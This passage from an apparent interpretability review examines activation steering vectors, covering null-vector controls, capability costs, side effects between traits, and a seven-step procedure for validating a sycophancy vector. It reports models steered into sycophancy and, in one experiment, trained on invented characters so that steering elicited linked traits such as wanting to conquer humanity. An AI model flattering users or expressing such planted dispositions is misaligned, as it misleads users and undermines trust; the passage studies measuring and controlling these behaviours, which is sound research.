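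These controls can't rule out contamination. In the toy example, the vector mixes the disposition with "I have been instructed". A random vector would contain little of either, and shuffling the labels flips both together, so neither control separates them. If being instructed also raised the score, the contaminated vector would beat the controls by even more. Raj cautions that the results show an effect specific to the learned direction but don't show that the direction is a unique mechanism for the behaviour. Luo and colleagues' data support this, since controls with a cosine of only about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect.

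### The frontier between behaviour and capability

How strong a vector is matters little if using it ruins the model. Raj therefore looks for the largest gain available within a fixed limit on damage, and calls the result a behaviour–capability frontier. The layer comes first, chosen by behaviour alone. Raj then tries coefficients from −2 to 2 and measures accuracy on three tests, of academic knowledge, school science and everyday situations. A coefficient a is acceptable if:

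lowest of the three lower bounds on the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

The lower bounds come from 95% confidence intervals, and ε is the budget. Raj picks the acceptable coefficient with the largest gain, then keeps it fixed and repeats both kinds of measurement on new questions. Raj tests each budget on 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction.

| Budget | Combinations with any acceptable steering | Held up on new questions |
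|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The gains carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. At the strictest budget, most failures came from the accuracy limit, though measurement uncertainty may explain some of them.

A budget limits losses only on the measures it covers. With a budget of 3 points, steering still lowered accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems by about 10 points on average and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

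Raj also had a judge score free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, which was a useful check on whether steering had any directional effect.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rises in the right order, but hallucination rises whichever way the vector points, as it would if steering simply damaged the answers. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings. When Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three human raters, agreement fell well short of the level they required.

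### Steering with one vector and measuring another behaviour

Side effects on other traits are hard to predict from the vectors alone. Raj steered with each behaviour's vector while measuring each of the other six, 1,176 times in all. The cosine between two vectors weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would rise or fall (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted how far. Feng and colleagues steered with the vector for "nervous", which has a correlation of 0.60 with the vector for "careless". This also changed carelessness, though less than nervousness.

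Hahm and colleagues created side effects on purpose and compared prompting with steering. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours, such as loving owls and loving acacias. They prompted or steered the model toward only the first behaviour. They built the steering vectors with the persona-vector recipe. The table shows the percentage of answers with the second behaviour.

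| First behaviour → second behaviour | Prompt | Vector | Vector after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls → prefers acacias | 56 | 60 | 70 |
| Likes quantum mechanics → wants to conquer humanity | 47 | 90 | 80 |
| Explains science like a rubber duck → discourages friendships | 45 | 70 | 60 |

Without the training on documents, steering didn't produce the second behaviour either. The owl vector therefore also brings out the acacia behaviour, as it should if it captures what the prompt evokes in this model. The sizes of the prompting and steering effects aren't comparable, because the prompt figures are averages over three prompts and the steering figures are the best results over many layers and coefficients. Steering produced the second behaviour only in limited ranges of layers and coefficients.

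For the last column, Hahm and colleagues extracted a vector for the second behaviour and removed that component from the first vector, but the side effect remained. Overlap between the two vectors therefore can't fully explain it. One habit of a character may lead later layers to represent the whole character. Removing a component worked for Hiramatsu and colleagues' unsafe vectors but not here, so researchers who use this method have to measure the unwanted behaviour again afterwards.

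### A procedure for a sycophancy vector

The following steps apply these checks to a vector derived from "be sycophantic". Each step is labeled "published" if researchers have already used this kind of test on steering vectors, or "inference" if it extends or combines their results.

| Step | Rival explanation | Result that counts as failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched contrasts | Wording, length or format | Length and layout alone still separate the two sets of answers | Published, except the classifier check |
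| 2. Unrelated instruction | Obeying any instruction | An order to write short sentences also moves activations along the vector | Inference |
| 3. New formats and languages | Features of the source texts | The vector fails on questions where the written prompt works | Published, except the comparison with the prompt |
| 4. Matched null vectors | A large or disruptive push | Many control vectors increase flattery as much | Published, except the vector for another trait |
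| 5. Side effects | Another trait that raises the same score | The vector and the prompt have different side effects | Inference from published parts |
| 6. Sweep of strengths | Damaged text | Flattery rises only as the answers deteriorate | Published |
| 7. Two-way interchange | A route to flattery that the prompt doesn't use | Swapping the vector's component does little, though swapping the whole activation works | Inference from published parts |

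Before starting, researchers should divide the questions into three sets, one for extracting the vector, one for choosing the layer and coefficient, and one for the final tests. If they test the vector on the same questions they used to choose the settings, the chosen settings may score well only by luck.

The first step is to write pairs of instructions with the same length and layout, one demanding flattery and the other frankness. Twenty pairs would halve the random effect of wording compared with the usual five. The questions should cover poems, business plans, sums and medical beliefs, and the user should be right in half of them. To check the match, researchers can train a simple classifier on the answers' length, punctuation and layout. If it can distinguish flattering from frank answers that were left out of its training, the vector probably contains those features too.

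A vector from a cleaner contrast won't necessarily steer better. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* compared its usual German vector, from texts in which both the question and the answer changed language, with one from texts in which only the answer changed. The optimised text worked about equally well for both. The benefit of matching the questions may appear only in the side effects.

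**Step 2.** The control prompts ask for something unrelated to flattery, and their answers contain no sycophancy. The swaps with the toy vector showed that such prompts move activations along a contaminated vector but not along a pure one. One control should be as unusual as the order to flatter, such as "answer like a medieval knight", because opposite prompts may already cancel the effect of ordinary instructions.

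The controls should also differ from one another. In *Who is In Charge?*, the vector seemed to strengthen obedience to any instruction. It shortened the answer when the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user asked for more than 30, and did so again when the two requests were swapped. However, a vector for brevity would have had the same effect. Using one control that asks for short answers and another that asks for long ones would help separate the two explanations.

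**Step 3.** A vector extracted from English conversations has to work on multiple-choice questions, in French, and on topics missing from the extraction set. The output should also be checked for traces of the extraction prompts, since some function vectors have carried over brackets and French words. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested them on the other subject. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their gain on the other. For one vector that reduced sycophancy in Llama 2, the gain fell from 0.132 to 0.008. The written prompt needs testing on the same questions, because if it makes the model flatter less in French, the vector should too.

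**Step 4.** Twenty controls are too few, because the real vector would outperform all of them by chance about 5% of the time. With 320 controls, as Luo and colleagues used, that falls to 0.3%. Researchers should report each control's cosine with the real vector, so that readers can see which controls are near copies of it. A vector for another trait, such as humour, extracted with the same recipe, is a useful addition because it keeps much of what comes from being instructed, which the other controls lose.

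**Step 5.** The most informative side effect of sycophancy is a change in accuracy that depends on whether the user is right. The table shows how steering should change accuracy, depending on what the vector contains.

| Content of the vector | User is wrong | User is right | User gives no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Falls | Holds or rises | No change |
| A tendency to say false things | Falls | Falls | Falls |
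| Enthusiasm without agreement | No change | No change | No change |
| Opposition to the user | Rises | Falls | No change |

Luo and colleagues used the first two columns to test vectors meant to reduce sycophancy in two models, each scored in two ways. In all four cases the models did better when the user was wrong, which would count as a success in an ordinary evaluation. In three of the four they also did worse when the user was right, so those vectors may have made the models contradict users whether or not they were wrong. When human raters scored free-form answers, DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed both parts of the test, but Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement when the user was wrong.

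Researchers would then take steered and prompted answers with equal amounts of flattery and compare them on other traits, such as length, hedging and refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is included because steered and prompted personas can differ so much in safety. Two wordings of the sycophancy prompt will also produce somewhat different answers, which gives a fair standard for the vector. It fails if steered answers differ from prompted ones on these traits by more than the two wordings' answers differ from each other.

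**Step 6.** The sweep covers both negative and positive coefficients and records flattery, coherence and accuracy at each one. A sycophancy vector should increase flattery in one direction and reduce it in the other. If flattery rises in both directions, as hallucination did in Raj's free-form test, the more likely cause is damage to the model. The vector also fails if no coefficient produces as much flattery as the prompt while keeping the answers as coherent, although this could be because one constant vector is too simple a tool rather than because its content is wrong.

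**Step 7.** The last test is the interchange described in the section on causal abstraction. Researchers should run it in both directions and include the extra source runs that separate the disposition from the instruction to display it. If whole-state patching has no effect at the chosen layer, they should try another layer. A vector that passes the earlier steps but fails this one can still work well for making the model more or less sycophantic, but to explain how the prompt does so, researchers would have to look at other directions, layers or tokens.
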